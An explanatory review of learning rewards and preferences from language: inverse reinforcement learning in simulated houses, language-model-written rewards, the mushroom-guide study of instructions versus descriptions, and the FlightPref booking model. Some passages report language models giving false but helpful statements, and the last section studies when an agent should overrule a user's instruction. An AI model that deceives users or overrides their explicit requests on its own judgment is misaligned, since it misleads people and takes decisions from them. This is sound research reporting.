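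The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. All three reward methods in it use an exact planner.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| GAIL | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| Reward learned by IRL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward fitted to the true rewards | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

In new houses, the reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) led to success about four times as often as the cloned policy. The difference was largest on tasks that required moving an object, where the cloned policy never succeeded and the learned reward led to success 32.1% of the time. The learned reward's errors included confusing objects or places and, often, giving the agent credit for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

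### How much the planner contributed

Fu and colleagues conclude that learning rewards generalises better than learning policies. The numbers support a narrower claim, for two reasons.

The cloned policy was already weak in training, where it failed on about 60% of the tasks it had practised. Its 8.5% success rate in new houses therefore reflects poor learning as well as poor transfer. That rate was 21% of its training rate, compared with 54% for the IRL reward. This still favours the reward, but by less than the raw scores do. Fu and colleagues suspect that cloning is especially hard when one policy has to serve many houses and the commands name only a goal. The cloned policy is also a poor guide to what policies can do in general. By 2024, a policy trained on far more data could follow routes in unfamiliar buildings about as reliably as people, although it was given step-by-step directions.

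The other, more important reason is that the planner that turned the learned reward into actions had a complete map of each test house and could look up the reward at every position. The cloned policy received only the views from where it stood. If an agent starts in a bedroom of an unfamiliar house, those views may contain no sign of the fruit bowl, and even a policy that interpreted the command perfectly would have to guess which door to take.

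Fu and colleagues also tried their rewards without the exact planner, using DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method in which the agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Because a randomly moving agent almost never reaches the goal, they ran a second version with *shaping*, which adds rewards for progress. The table gives the success rates in new houses, in percent.

| Reward | Exact planner | DQN with shaping | DQN without shaping |
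|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by IRL | 36.4 | 14.9 | 8.0 |
| Fitted to the true rewards | 65.7 | 57.5 | 9.2 |

Without shaping, the IRL reward did no better than the cloned policy's 8.5%, even though DQN could train in the new house first. Shaping raised the result to 14.9%, but Fu and colleagues calculated the shaping from the exact solution, so this figure also depends on the map.

The second row helps to separate the causes. Without shaping, even the network fitted to the true rewards reached only 9.2%, so the main obstacle there was finding the goal. With shaping, that network reached 57.5% but the IRL reward only 14.9%, so the IRL reward must have an additional weakness. Fu and colleagues think the weakness is noise. An exact planner can still find the large reward at the goal when small false rewards are scattered around a house, but an agent learning by trial and error may collect the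 small ones and never find the large one. The IRL reward with DQN and shaping scored only 12.9% even in the training houses, so new surroundings don't explain the weakness.

The experiment shows that a reward learned in some houses can identify the goal in others well enough for an exact planner to complete about a third of the tasks. This is useful for a robot in a mapped building, but it doesn't establish that a robot in an unmapped house should learn rewards instead of a policy. A fair comparison of the two methods would give the map to both or to neither.

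The best-controlled comparison in the data is between IRL and GAIL, which had the same planner and the same training score. IRL scored 8 points higher in new houses, which suggests that the way of learning the reward matters too, but this result isn't evidence about policies.

### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write the reward as code. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the best-known example, Eureka. In Eureka, a language model receives a task description and the simulator's source code and writes a reward function. After a policy has trained on that reward, the model revises its code based on a summary of the training statistics. The resulting rewards were better than those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

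This is good evidence that language models can write useful rewards, but weak evidence that a command will transfer to a new place. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that each revision requires a full round of reinforcement learning. Eureka also uses the true measure of success to choose among its candidate rewards, and a robot given a new command by its owner has no such measure.

*SEES* (2026) tests the translation from words to goal more directly. GPT-5.6 Sol read robot instructions and wrote a program for each that checks whether the robot has succeeded. Across 900 attempts at 18 household tasks, the programs' results matched the benchmark's official checks 95.9% of the time, and on 13 of the tasks they always matched. The programs could read from the simulator whether the gripper was holding an object, so they didn't have to determine this from a camera image.

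A single check at the end is a sparse reward, the kind DQN failed to learn from in the simulated houses. A *reward machine* divides the task into stages and gives a reward for completing each one. For a locked room, the stages might be picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. In *RM-VLM* (2026), a language model wrote 120 reward machines from task descriptions. Of these, 114 gave the same rewards as the reference version for the same events, and the other six were malformed. Policies trained with this method solved the tasks in a simple grid world almost perfectly, but success rates were above 65% on only three of four robot-arm tasks. For these tasks, stating the goal correctly now seems easier than learning to reach it.

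Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, went further and tested whether a trained agent could use a new reward machine immediately. Their policy receives a description of the current stage, such as "pick up a blue key", in numerical form, so it can treat similar stages of different tasks alike. After training on two tasks, the agent solved a third that combined familiar stages in a new way, without further training. This was a single demonstration in the same kind of grid world. The agent also learned to find keys and open doors in maps that changed every episode, but it had trained on such maps, so they differed less from its training than Fu and colleagues' new houses did.

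A language model can also infer the reward from demonstrations, as IRL does. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) give a model examples of successful and unsuccessful states and ask for code that scores the successful ones higher. They keep the best programs, show the model which states those programs get wrong, and repeat. For randomly generated mazes, the method produced one reward program that takes both the state and a written goal as input. Agents trained on it succeeded in 92% of episodes, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward and 31% for GAIL. GRACE used 8 demonstrations per task, while GAIL had 2,000.

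Recognising success correctly was not always enough to train a successful agent. The programs separated successful from unsuccessful states perfectly on every maze task, but on one task, which involved opening a matching door, agents trained with the written reward succeeded in only 35% of episodes, compared with 79% for the true reward. On other tasks, Sapora and colleagues found that agents can get stuck when a correct reward gives no credit for partial progress, and that asking the model to add such credit helped. The programs read a symbolic description of the maze, and the researchers acknowledge that code is poorly suited to raw camera images.

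So measured transfer across commands and surroundings remains limited. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) describes most earlier rewards from language models as written for single tasks, and aims to handle variants of a task. None of these results compares a policy with a learned reward when both have the same information about an unfamiliar house, which the 2019 experiment also left untested.

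### What a complete goal leaves open

All these tests use commands that state a complete goal, so the learned reward doesn't cover choices the command leaves out. For "move the cup to the bathroom", the reward is the same whether the agent carries the cup over a white carpet or around it.

Mathematically, IRL can learn preferences as well as goals. If the demonstrators had avoided the carpet whenever they could, the formula would have assigned carpets a lower reward. But Fu and colleagues generated their demonstrations with a reward of 10 for completing the task, so the data contained no household preferences to learn.

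*Masked IRL* (2025) addresses instructions that state only part of what a person wants. It pairs each instruction with demonstrations and uses a language model to work out which features of the situation matter. The learned reward then depends only on those features. The missing information has to come from the demonstrations, so someone must first show the robot what they want.

A booking agent that learned only the goal of "I'd like the JetBlue flight" could store it as a reward of 1 for booking any JetBlue flight, the same general form that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used for toys and rooms. Unlike a memorised choice of the third row, this reward still applies to next week's list of flights. But the agent would book a $500 JetBlue flight for a thrifty traveller as well as for one loyal to JetBlue, because the sentence didn't mention the fare and the reward has no term for it.

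## Why an instruction gives no guidance when the options change

Suppose no JetBlue flight is on sale in the traveller's second week. An agent that stored the goal "book a JetBlue flight" gives every flight on the list a reward of 0, so it has no reason to prefer any of them. Sumers and colleagues used a mushroom-picking game, small enough to count every case, to work out how useful an instruction is once the options change and what the speaker could say instead.

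### One instruction and 84 patches

The game has nine kinds of mushroom. Each has a colour and a texture, and both add a fixed amount to its value.

| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (+2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red (0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue (−2) | −1 | −2 | −3 |

A forager comes to a patch with three different kinds of mushroom and picks one. There are 84 possible patches. The forager doesn't know the mushrooms' values, but a guide does, and the guide can say one thing before the picking starts.

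Suppose the guide says "Take the spotted red mushroom". The *literal listener*, a model of a hearer who uses only the fixed meaning of the words, takes that mushroom if the patch has one and otherwise picks at random. Its policy π(a | u, s) is therefore

- 1 for the mushroom that u names and 0 for the other two, if the named mushroom is in the patch
- 1/3 for each mushroom, if it is not.

The spotted red mushroom can share a patch with any two of the other eight kinds, so it appears in 28 of the 84 possible patches, or a third. The instruction determines the choice in those 28 patches but gives no guidance in the other 56, and in this sense an instruction is a partial policy.

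An instruction can also lead the listener to a worse choice. Of the 28 patches with a spotted red mushroom, 13 also have a solid or spotted green one, and either green mushroom is worth more than the red. The literal listener still takes the red one, because it follows an instruction that the guide chose for a patch where the red mushroom was the best option.

Picking at random is sometimes acceptable. *Position* (2026) distinguishes a speaker who doesn't care which option the listener takes from one who has preferences but leaves them unstated. An indifferent traveller loses nothing if the agent picks any flight once JetBlue is no longer an option. But both travellers may give the same instruction, and the literal listener treats them alike.

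### What a description changes

A description states what is valued without naming an action. In this game, it gives the value of one feature, as in "Green is +2". The literal listener then scores green mushrooms at 2 and all others at 0, because it has no information about the other features, whose possible values average 0. It chooses each mushroom with a probability proportional to exp(3 × score). If the patch has one green mushroom, the listener picks it 99.5% of the time.

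The description helps in the 63 of 84 patches that contain both green and non-green mushrooms, but not in the 20 without green or the one that is all green. It therefore affects three quarters of future choices, compared with a third for the instruction. But it is less precise than the instruction, because a listener who finds a spotted green and a striped green mushroom will take either.

One can compare utterances by the average reward they produce over all 84 patches. Always taking the best mushroom would earn 1.75, and picking at random would earn 0. An instruction to take a mushroom of value v yields v in a third of the patches. In the rest it yields the average of the other eight kinds, which is −v/8 because the nine values add up to 0. Its average reward is v/3 − (2/3)(v/8) = v/4. The best possible instruction, "Take the spotted green mushroom", therefore yields 0.75, and "Take the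 spotted red mushroom" yields 0.25. A similar calculation gives 1.28 for "Green is +2" and 0.96 for "Blue is −2".

### How far ahead the speaker looks

Sumers and colleagues assume that a helpful speaker tries to maximise the listener's reward. What the speaker should say then depends on the *horizon* H, the number of choices the listener will make after one utterance. The speaker can see only the first patch. The value of an utterance is

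U = (1/H) × present value + (1 − 1/H) × future value

where the present value is the average reward the listener will get in the patch on view, and the future value is the average over all patches that might come later. With H = 1 only the present counts. With H = 4 it has a weight of one quarter, because three of the four choices lie in unknown patches.

Take a patch with a spotted red mushroom and two blue ones, one solid and one striped. The formula gives these values for three things the guide could say:

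| Utterance | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "Green is +2" | −1.33 | −0.03 | 0.62 | 1.02 |

At H = 1 the instruction is the best choice by a narrow margin, because it identifies the best mushroom with certainty. "Blue is −2" is almost as useful in this patch and stays useful in others, so it becomes the best choice at H = 2. "Green is +2" is useless in this patch, which has no green mushrooms, but it is the best choice at H = 9 and above. The speaker that Sumers and colleagues simulated made the same switches, from the spotted red mushroom to blue and then to green.

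They found the same shift when they repeated the simulation for every starting patch. A precursor to the study, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), reports that speakers who could use either form used only descriptions when H was above 2.

### Learning more from an instruction than it states

Listeners usually take more from an utterance than its literal content. If Alice says that she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she didn't eat them all, because in that case she would have said "all". The *pragmatic listener* of Sumers and colleagues makes the same kind of inference about rewards. It needs a model of how the speaker chooses words, which it then runs backwards:

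S(u | w, s, H) ∝ exp(β · U)

L(w | s, u, H) ∝ S(u | w, s, H) · P(w)

Here w is the list of feature values and plays the same role as the traveller's weights θ. P(w) is the listener's prior belief about w, and β sets how reliably the speaker chooses the best utterance.

In a smaller version of the game, a patch has only two mushrooms, one spotted red and one solid red, and the guide names one of them. The listener initially thinks that spots are equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and that solid is worth 0. With H = 1 and β = 3, a guide for whom spots are worth +1 names the spotted mushroom with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or 0.95, while a guide for whom they are worth −1 names it with probability 0.05. After hearing "Take the spotted one", the listener is 95% sure that spots are good. If it next finds a spotted green and a solid green mushroom, it will usually take the spotted one, while the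 literal listener picks at random.

The instruction has become evidence about the reward function, much as a demonstration is in inverse reinforcement learning. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the agent likewise treats a reward function written by a designer as evidence about what the designer wants, instead of taking it as final.

A pragmatic agent could infer from the first booking that the traveller probably values flying JetBlue at more than the extra $100 it cost. But it would infer the same about both the thrifty traveller and the loyal one.

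### Misjudging the speaker

How far the listener should generalise depends on the speaker's horizon (H), which is the number of patches the speaker has in mind. If a guide is thinking only of the patch with two blue mushrooms, "Take the spotted red mushroom" means that it is better than those two. If the guide is thinking of ten patches, the same words suggest that spotted red is one of the best mushrooms anywhere, which is false. In the 2022 forerunner, the researchers simulated speakers with H = 1 and found that listeners who assumed a longer horizon did worse on future patches than the literal listener, which at least draws no false conclusions from an instruction.

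Current assistants that store preferences face a version of this problem. One open question listed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) is which tasks and time windows a stored preference may apply to.

Sumers and colleagues' solution is to treat the horizon as unknown and infer it together with the rewards:

L(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H S(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

The form of the utterance is evidence about the speaker's horizon, because speakers with short horizons favour instructions. Suppose the guide at the patch with two blue mushrooms could say only "Take the spotted red mushroom" or "Blue is −2". With β = 3, the guide gives the instruction 51% of the time if H = 1 and 17% of the time if H = 4. A listener that knew the rewards and thought the two horizons equally likely would be 75% sure of H = 1 after hearing the instruction. The full model doesn't know the rewards, but it makes the same kind of adjustment,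 so it generalises less from instructions than from descriptions.

A listener can also misjudge how literally a speaker means the words. In a building task from *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three language models received incomplete instructions. When the speaker meant them to fill the gaps from context, they did so in 89% to 98% of cases. They still tended to do this when the speaker meant the words literally, though less consistently, even after the contextual reading had often proved wrong.

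### What 99 guides said

To test whether people choose their words as the model predicts, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 participants online to act as mushroom guides. The participants learned the feature values, passed a quiz on them and could look them up at any time. Each then advised 28 tourists. Each tourist's itinerary had one visible patch and zero, one or three unknown ones, for horizons of 1, 2 and 4.

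The guides built their advice from drop-down menus, which offered nine instructions and 16 descriptions. The researchers removed the neutral features and the value 0 from the descriptions so that choosing one took about as much effort as choosing an instruction. After excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks, they had 99 guides and 2,772 utterances (1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions).

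The guides preferred instructions at horizon H = 1 and descriptions at H = 2 and H = 4. Almost all the change came between H = 1 and H = 2, and the further shift at H = 4 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

This matches the theory, but the set-up made the result more likely. The researchers told the guides that a tourist who couldn't find the named mushroom would choose at random. Someone advising a friend might expect the friend to work out that spots are good, and so have less reason to switch to a description.

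### How much the listeners learned

The researchers then gave the 2,772 utterances to several model listeners. The table from Sumers and colleagues has two measures, future reward and regret. Future reward is the average over all 84 patches, as above. Regret is the listener's total shortfall from the best possible choices over 25 patches, when it also learns from the mushrooms it picks. Lower regret is better.

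| Listener | Future reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Hears nothing and learns alone | not given | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more than the one that knew it. Sumers and colleagues explain this by noting that guides with H = 1 in the experiment did not always speak as the model predicted. The listener that knew the horizon did better on regret, however. Both differences are small, and the gap between these two listeners and the literal listener matters more.

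Always assuming H = 4 was also much better than listening literally, although the simulation results had suggested that assuming too long a horizon would be a mistake. All the speakers in that simulation had H = 1, but about two thirds of the utterances in the experiment were for tourists with more than one patch to visit.

The researchers chose β = 3 because it worked best on these same utterances, which could have inflated the pragmatic listeners' scores. The effect is probably small, since the listener that infers H scores between 0.91 and 0.94 for every integer β from 2 to 10.

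The pragmatic listener, which inferred the horizon, earned 0.42 more per patch than the literal listener after an instruction, but 0.07 less after a description. Based on these averages, a listener that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have earned about 0.97.

Even that is well below the 1.28 that a literal listener earns from "Green is +2". In this game, a listener gains more from hearing the most useful description than from interpreting the guides' actual advice cleverly. But a guide with a one-patch tourist often had no reason to mention green.

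Another cause of the literal listener's regret is that it keeps obeying an instruction whenever the named mushroom is available, even if its own experience shows that another is better. This speeds up its learning at first but later holds it back. In 57% of their instructions, the guides named something other than the best of the nine kinds. A listener told to "Take the solid green mushroom" keeps taking solid green ones even after it has learned that spotted green ones are probably worth more.

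### Exaggeration

The loss on descriptions occurs because the listener wrongly models the guide as caring only about the tourist's reward, which exaggeration can increase. In a patch with one spotted mushroom, a literal listener who hears "Spotted is +1" takes the mushroom 91% of the time. The false statement "Spotted is +2" raises this to 99.5%.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, had already simulated a guide of this kind that considered only the patch in view. Its statements were true 36% of the time. Its listeners earned more than twice as much in that patch as listeners who heard a true statement chosen at random, but slightly less on average across all patches. When the guide considered a wider range of patches, its statements were true more often.

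The human guides almost always told the truth, even where exaggerating would have helped. The pragmatic listener didn't account for this, so after "Spotted is +1" it still assigned substantial probability to +2. Trusting descriptions more would probably have reduced the loss. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues later proposed a model in which speakers value both true beliefs and good choices.

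*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) put seven language models in the guide's place and found that not all of them behaved like the human guides. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always told the truth, but most of the models made more false statements when they reasoned before answering, and many of those statements were helpful.

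### When an instruction is the better choice

Instructions are sufficient under close supervision. If the guide accompanies the forager and gives an instruction at every patch, the forager earns the maximum average of 1.75 without needing to know why one mushroom is better than another. A person who watches a robot arm and corrects each movement is supervising just as closely.

The advantage of instructions also grows with the number of options. When all nine kinds are in view, "Take the spotted green mushroom" still identifies one, while "Green is +2" leaves three. Because each patch has only three mushrooms, descriptions do better relative to instructions in this game than they would with a long list of flights.

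The speaker's formula doesn't account for the effort of giving reasons. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* compares "Don't eat the berries" with a longer version that adds that the berries are poisonous. The longer version would usually help the learner more, but a teacher who also wants to be brief may leave out the reason.

Some preferences also can't be captured by a reward that depends only on the present choice. Suppose someone wants one green mushroom and one red one, in either order. The value of a green mushroom depends on what is already in the basket, so no fixed value for green is right. The instruction "Take a green one, then a red one" expresses the wish easily. Sumers and colleagues accept that following instructions may be best for such history-dependent preferences, although a designer could sometimes handle them by including the basket's contents in the state.

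### What the menus left out

The guides in the experiment could consult a table of exact values. A traveller has no such table for the trade-off between airline and fare, and might describe it badly or not at all. For example, "I don't mind paying a bit more for JetBlue" doesn't specify how much more.

The model also assumes that the listener knows what every word refers to. A robot that can't reliably connect "spotted" with the right object will make errors that reasoning about the speaker can't fix. And picking a mushroom takes one step, so the listener never has to plan.

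Each guide spoke once, and the tourist couldn't ask questions. Newer speaker models plan a series of messages as the listener's knowledge changes, but *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) notes that researchers had tested them only with simulated listeners.

Finally, every utterance on the menus was either an instruction or a description of a single feature. When people speak freely, they mix the two, sometimes in one sentence, as in "Take the spotted red one, because the blue ones are poisonous". Even a plain request may contain a hint about the reason for it, and Lin and colleagues' model for flights is meant to use such hints.

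## Inferring preferences from the action and the choice of words

"The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" can refer to the same flight. An agent that turns each request into a booking and keeps only the booking will infer the same preferences from both. Lin and colleagues designed their model to infer different preferences, because a traveller who says "JetBlue" when they could have said "expensive" gives some evidence about which feature matters more to them.

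### One choice fits many preferences

Suppose a traveller can choose among three flights. Flight A is an expensive JetBlue flight, and B and C are cheap flights on other airlines. The traveller has one weight for flying JetBlue and one for paying a high price, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The agent starts by treating all 25 pairs of weights as equally likely, including the unrealistic ones in which the traveller prefers to pay more.

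Flight A scores the sum of the two weights, while B and C score 0. Ten of the 25 pairs have a positive sum, and a traveller with any of these always books A. Five pairs add up to zero, which makes all three flights equally good, so the traveller books A a third of the time. With the other ten pairs, the traveller never books it.

When the agent sees a booking for A, it therefore counts each of the first ten pairs fully and each of the five tied pairs as a third, for a total of 11⅔. JetBlue has the larger weight in four of the ten and two of the five, which come to 4⅔, or 40% of the total. High price has the larger weight in another 40%, and the weights are equal in the remaining 20%. The agent has learned that the traveller probably likes JetBlue, high prices or both, but not which matters more.

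The ambiguity gets worse with more features. Choosing flight A over B and C shows only that A scores at least as high as each of the others, and any weights that produce this result fit the choice perfectly. With eight features and five possible values for each weight, there are 390,625 sets of weights. If each of the three flights is equally likely to be the favourite, one choice still leaves about 130,000 of them. Household robots have the same difficulty. *Inferring the Unspoken* notes that one demonstration may show several regularities at once, so it can't establish by itself which ones the person cares about.

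### What the word "JetBlue" adds

Some travellers use a sentence only to identify a flight. Suppose one who wants flight A is equally likely to call it "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight". The wording then gives the agent no information beyond the choice of flight, and the percentages stay at 40, 20 and 40.

Other travellers use the sentence to describe what they care about. Suppose they name whichever feature has the larger weight, and pick one at random if the weights are equal. If such a traveller says "the JetBlue flight", we can rule out the ten pairs in which price has the larger weight. That leaves the ten pairs in which JetBlue does and the five equal pairs, which count half as much because the traveller would name JetBlue only half the time. There is then an 80% chance that JetBlue's weight is larger and a 20% chance that the weights are equal.

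Because the agent doesn't know which kind of speaker it has, Lin and colleagues' model assigns a probability to each kind. If these probabilities are equal, the result is 67%, 20% and 13%. "The expensive flight" would have given the same numbers in reverse order, so two sentences that select the same flight now lead to nearly opposite beliefs. The table also shows the percentages each method implies for the price weight alone.

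| Evidence used after "the JetBlue flight" | JetBlue's weight larger | Equal | Price's weight larger | Likes high prices | Dislikes high prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 40 | 20 | 40 | 66 | 14 |
| Wording only | 80 | 20 | 0 | 16 | 64 |
| Both | 67 | 20 | 13 | 32 | 48 |

The next week, the traveller gives no instruction, and the agent must choose between a cheap JetBlue flight and an expensive Delta flight. The JetBlue flight's score is the JetBlue weight and the Delta flight's score is the price weight, so the better flight is the one with the larger weight. An agent that learned only from the traveller's earlier action has a 40% chance of booking the worse flight whichever it picks, so it has to guess. An agent that learned from both the action and the wording books JetBlue, with a 13% chance of being wrong.

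The evidence in the last two columns conflicts. The booking suggests that the traveller likes high prices, since A was expensive, but the wording is evidence against this, because a feature that the speaker didn't name probably has a low weight. Together they leave the question open, which seems right because somebody may put up with a high fare to fly JetBlue and still prefer to pay less. Lin and colleagues raise this possibility about a similar example.

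The agent still can't tell the thrifty traveller from the loyal one after one sentence, because both used the same words. To tell them apart, it needs to see them word their requests differently or choose at other prices.

### The full model

The model of Lin and colleagues is a pragmatic listener, like the one in the mushroom game. In the notation used so far, with s for the list of flights and x for one flight on it, the listener computes

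L(θ | u, s) ∝ S(u | θ, s) · P(θ)

where P(θ) is its belief before hearing the sentence and S is the speaker model:

S(u | θ, s) = α · p_action(u | θ, s) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | θ)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the speaker's *nearsightedness*. At α = 1 the speaker cares only about getting the right flight now, and at α = 0 only about describing lasting preferences. The first term is

p_action(u | θ, s) = Σₓ p_refer(u | x, s) · p_opt(x | θ, s)

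Here p_opt is the probability that a speaker with weights θ wants flight x, and p_refer is the probability that the speaker uses the words u to refer to x. The second term, p_reward, is the probability that the speaker would describe those weights with the words u, regardless of which flights are on the list.

A traveller with weights of 1 for JetBlue and −0.5 for high price wants flight A, so p_opt is 1 and p_refer for "the JetBlue flight" is 0.5, which makes p_action 0.5. JetBlue has the larger weight, so p_reward is 1. With α = 0.5, the phrase has a probability of 0.75. For a traveller with weights of 0.5 and 1, p_action is also 0.5 but p_reward is 0, so the probability is 0.25. Hearing "the JetBlue flight" makes the first traveller three times as likely as the second.

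The formula has a weakness that appears with weights of 0.5 and −1. A traveller with these weights would never book flight A, yet the sentence still gets a probability of 0.5 because p_reward doesn't depend on the list. In effect, the model treats each sentence as either a pointer or a description, and if it is a description, flight A provides no evidence. The problem would disappear if the traveller also clicked on flight A, because the agent could then multiply the probability of the click by the probability of the words and rule out every traveller who wouldn't want A.

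In the real system, neural networks replace the simple rules of the example. One network, trained as an ordinary instruction follower, estimates which flight a sentence refers to, and reversing it gives p_refer. A second network supplies p_reward by scoring how well a sentence fits a set of weights. Both start from BERT, a language model from 2018. The second network is harder to train because many sentences only point to a flight and have little to do with the weights. During training, Lin and colleagues let it estimate whether each sentence is a pointer or a description, so that it learns mainly from the descriptions. They also train it on false examples, such as a sentence with "delta" in place of "jetblue".

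### Booking flights for a stranger

To get real sentences, Lin and colleagues paired up crowd workers to play a booking game called FlightPref. One player, the user, saw eight randomly drawn weights for features such as airline, price, stops and arrival time, but the other, the assistant, didn't. Each game had six rounds, each with three new flights. The user described the best flight in the first round. After that, the assistant could book a flight without help or ask the user for another description. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking lost 20.

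The researchers collected 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some point to a single flight, such as "i like the flight that is $64". Others do little more than describe a preference, such as "anything but american". Many do both, such as "one stop that is short", which picks out a flight and hints at what the user likes.

After each round, the model uses its average estimate of the weights to choose one flight from each of 1,000 random sets of three. *Held-out accuracy* measures how often it picks the flight that is best under the true weights. Guessing would score 33%. The table gives the averages over the 91 games kept for testing.

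| What the listener uses | Held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Actions only (α = 1) | 52.8 |
| Wording only (α = 0) | 57.8 |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1 |
| Whichever of the first two is more accurate in each round | 62.9 |
| Three of the eight weights known exactly | 60.2 |
| Four of the eight weights known exactly | 64.7 |

Using actions alone corresponds to turning a command into behaviour and then applying inverse reinforcement learning, which Lin and colleagues take to be the approach of Fu and colleagues. The full model is 6.3 points better than using actions alone and 1.3 points better than using wording alone. It does almost as well as a listener that is given the exact values of three weights and no information about the other five.

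The 62.9% comes from an *oracle*, which takes the score of whichever method did better in each round, something no real agent could know. Examples from this comparison help to explain why the two methods complement each other. After a long message that rules out Delta and American, asks for JetBlue or Southwest and praises long stopovers, wording alone was 52 points more accurate. After "the cheaper the better", actions alone were 37 points more accurate. That message also sounds like a description, but it mentions only one feature, while the flight it selects also gives information about the other seven.

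### More choices and more words

The two sources of evidence improve at different rates over several rounds. Lin and colleagues found that the full model's lead over actions alone was largest after few utterances and tended to shrink as more came in, while its lead over wording alone tended to grow. They attribute this to users repeatedly mentioning the same few features, usually those with the most extreme weights, whereas each new booking depends on all eight.

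The earlier example shows the same effect. If the traveller asks for the cheap JetBlue flight over the expensive Delta in the second week, the agent that uses only actions rules out every pair in which price has the larger weight, and its 40, 20 and 40 become 80, 20 and 0. The agent that uses only wording reached the same numbers after the describing speaker's first sentence. If that speaker says "JetBlue" a second time, this agent's numbers change much less, to 89, 11 and 0.

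The advantage over wording alone was statistically significant only after five or more utterances. The researchers combined the cases with five and six utterances because there were fewer than 25 of each.

A later experiment tested how well preferences can be inferred from choices alone. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, simplified the flight task to four features and 624 simulated users. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends a flight and then learns which one the user wanted, but not why. A program that does the exact calculation picked the right flight from new sets 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. With so few possible users, five choices can rule out nearly all of them.

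People who played the assistant improved from 39% to 47%. Eight language models, the newest of them GPT-4.1 Mini, scored between 37% and 58% after five rounds, and most hardly improved after the first. Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on examples of an assistant at work. One of them, Gemma 2, rose from 37% to 61% when trained on an assistant that always gave the right answer, but to 76% when trained instead on the exact program's guesses, including its mistakes. This is probably because nobody can deduce the right answer in the first round, so examples that are always correct teach a model to be more confident than the evidence justifies.

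A high score doesn't prove that a trained model has formed a belief about the user. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the two trained versions of Gemma 2. The version trained on the program's guesses gave the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, and the version trained on right answers did so 69% of the time. The researchers could extract estimates of the user's weights from the middle layers of both versions, more accurately from the first.

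They also used these estimates to calculate explicitly which flight to recommend. The first version's own recommendations were about as good as its estimates allowed. The second version's estimates contained more information about the user than its recommendations used. So a booking agent may fail in a new context even though it has learned something useful about the traveller.

### Limits of the flight experiment

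Adding actions to wording raised accuracy by 1.3 points, which is small next to standard errors of about one point, although the gain passed a significance test that compared the methods on the same rounds. Using a speaker model to account for why the user chose these words over others made a larger difference, of four or five points. Wording alone gave 57.8% accuracy with the speaker model. When Lin and colleagues skipped it and predicted the weights directly from the words, accuracy was 53.6% with one method and 52.7% with another.

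Better methods might gain more from combining the two sources, and the oracle's 62.9% gives a rough idea of how much. But part of the oracle's lead is luck, because picking the better of two noisy scores after the fact raises the average. A simpler improvement is to identify the flight more reliably. The instruction-following network found the right flight only 74% of the time, and each error gave the listener false evidence. Skipping the updates after those errors increased the full model's lead over wording alone after six utterances by 4 points, to 6. In a real booking system, the user's click on the right flight would have much the same effect.

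The assigned preferences are a bigger reason for caution. Since the weights were random, some users had to ask for long stopovers or high fares, and the listener couldn't assume that people like to save money. Suppose the agent in the example knew that nobody enjoys paying more, so the price weight could only be −1, −0.5 or 0. A booking for the expensive JetBlue flight would then make it 92% likely that JetBlue has the larger weight, even without the user's words. In cases like this, random preferences make the wording look more useful than it would be with real customers.

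Other features of the game made the task easier than it would be in real life. Users could read their exact weights from the screen, and the weights never changed. The instructions asked them to imagine an assistant that would eventually book flights without their help, which encouraged them to describe their preferences. The 91 test games were also the highest-scoring ones, in which the players had communicated best. Someone in a hurry to book one ticket may reveal much less about their preferences.

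Finally, the users' weights and the model's estimates had the same linear form and covered the same eight features, so the model was never tested on a user whose preferences it couldn't represent.

### When obeying works better

An agent that has estimated the traveller's preferences can overrule an instruction. If a traveller who has always avoided long layovers asks for a flight with a nine-hour layover, the agent might suspect a mistake and book a different flight. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli and colleagues worked out when such disobedience helps.

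In the model, a person gives one order per round and sometimes orders the wrong thing. The probability of ordering an option is proportional to exp(score/T), where a higher T means a more erratic person. If two flights' scores differ by 1 and T = 1, the person orders the better one 73% of the time. An obedient agent then loses an average of 0.27 points per round compared with an agent that knows the weights.

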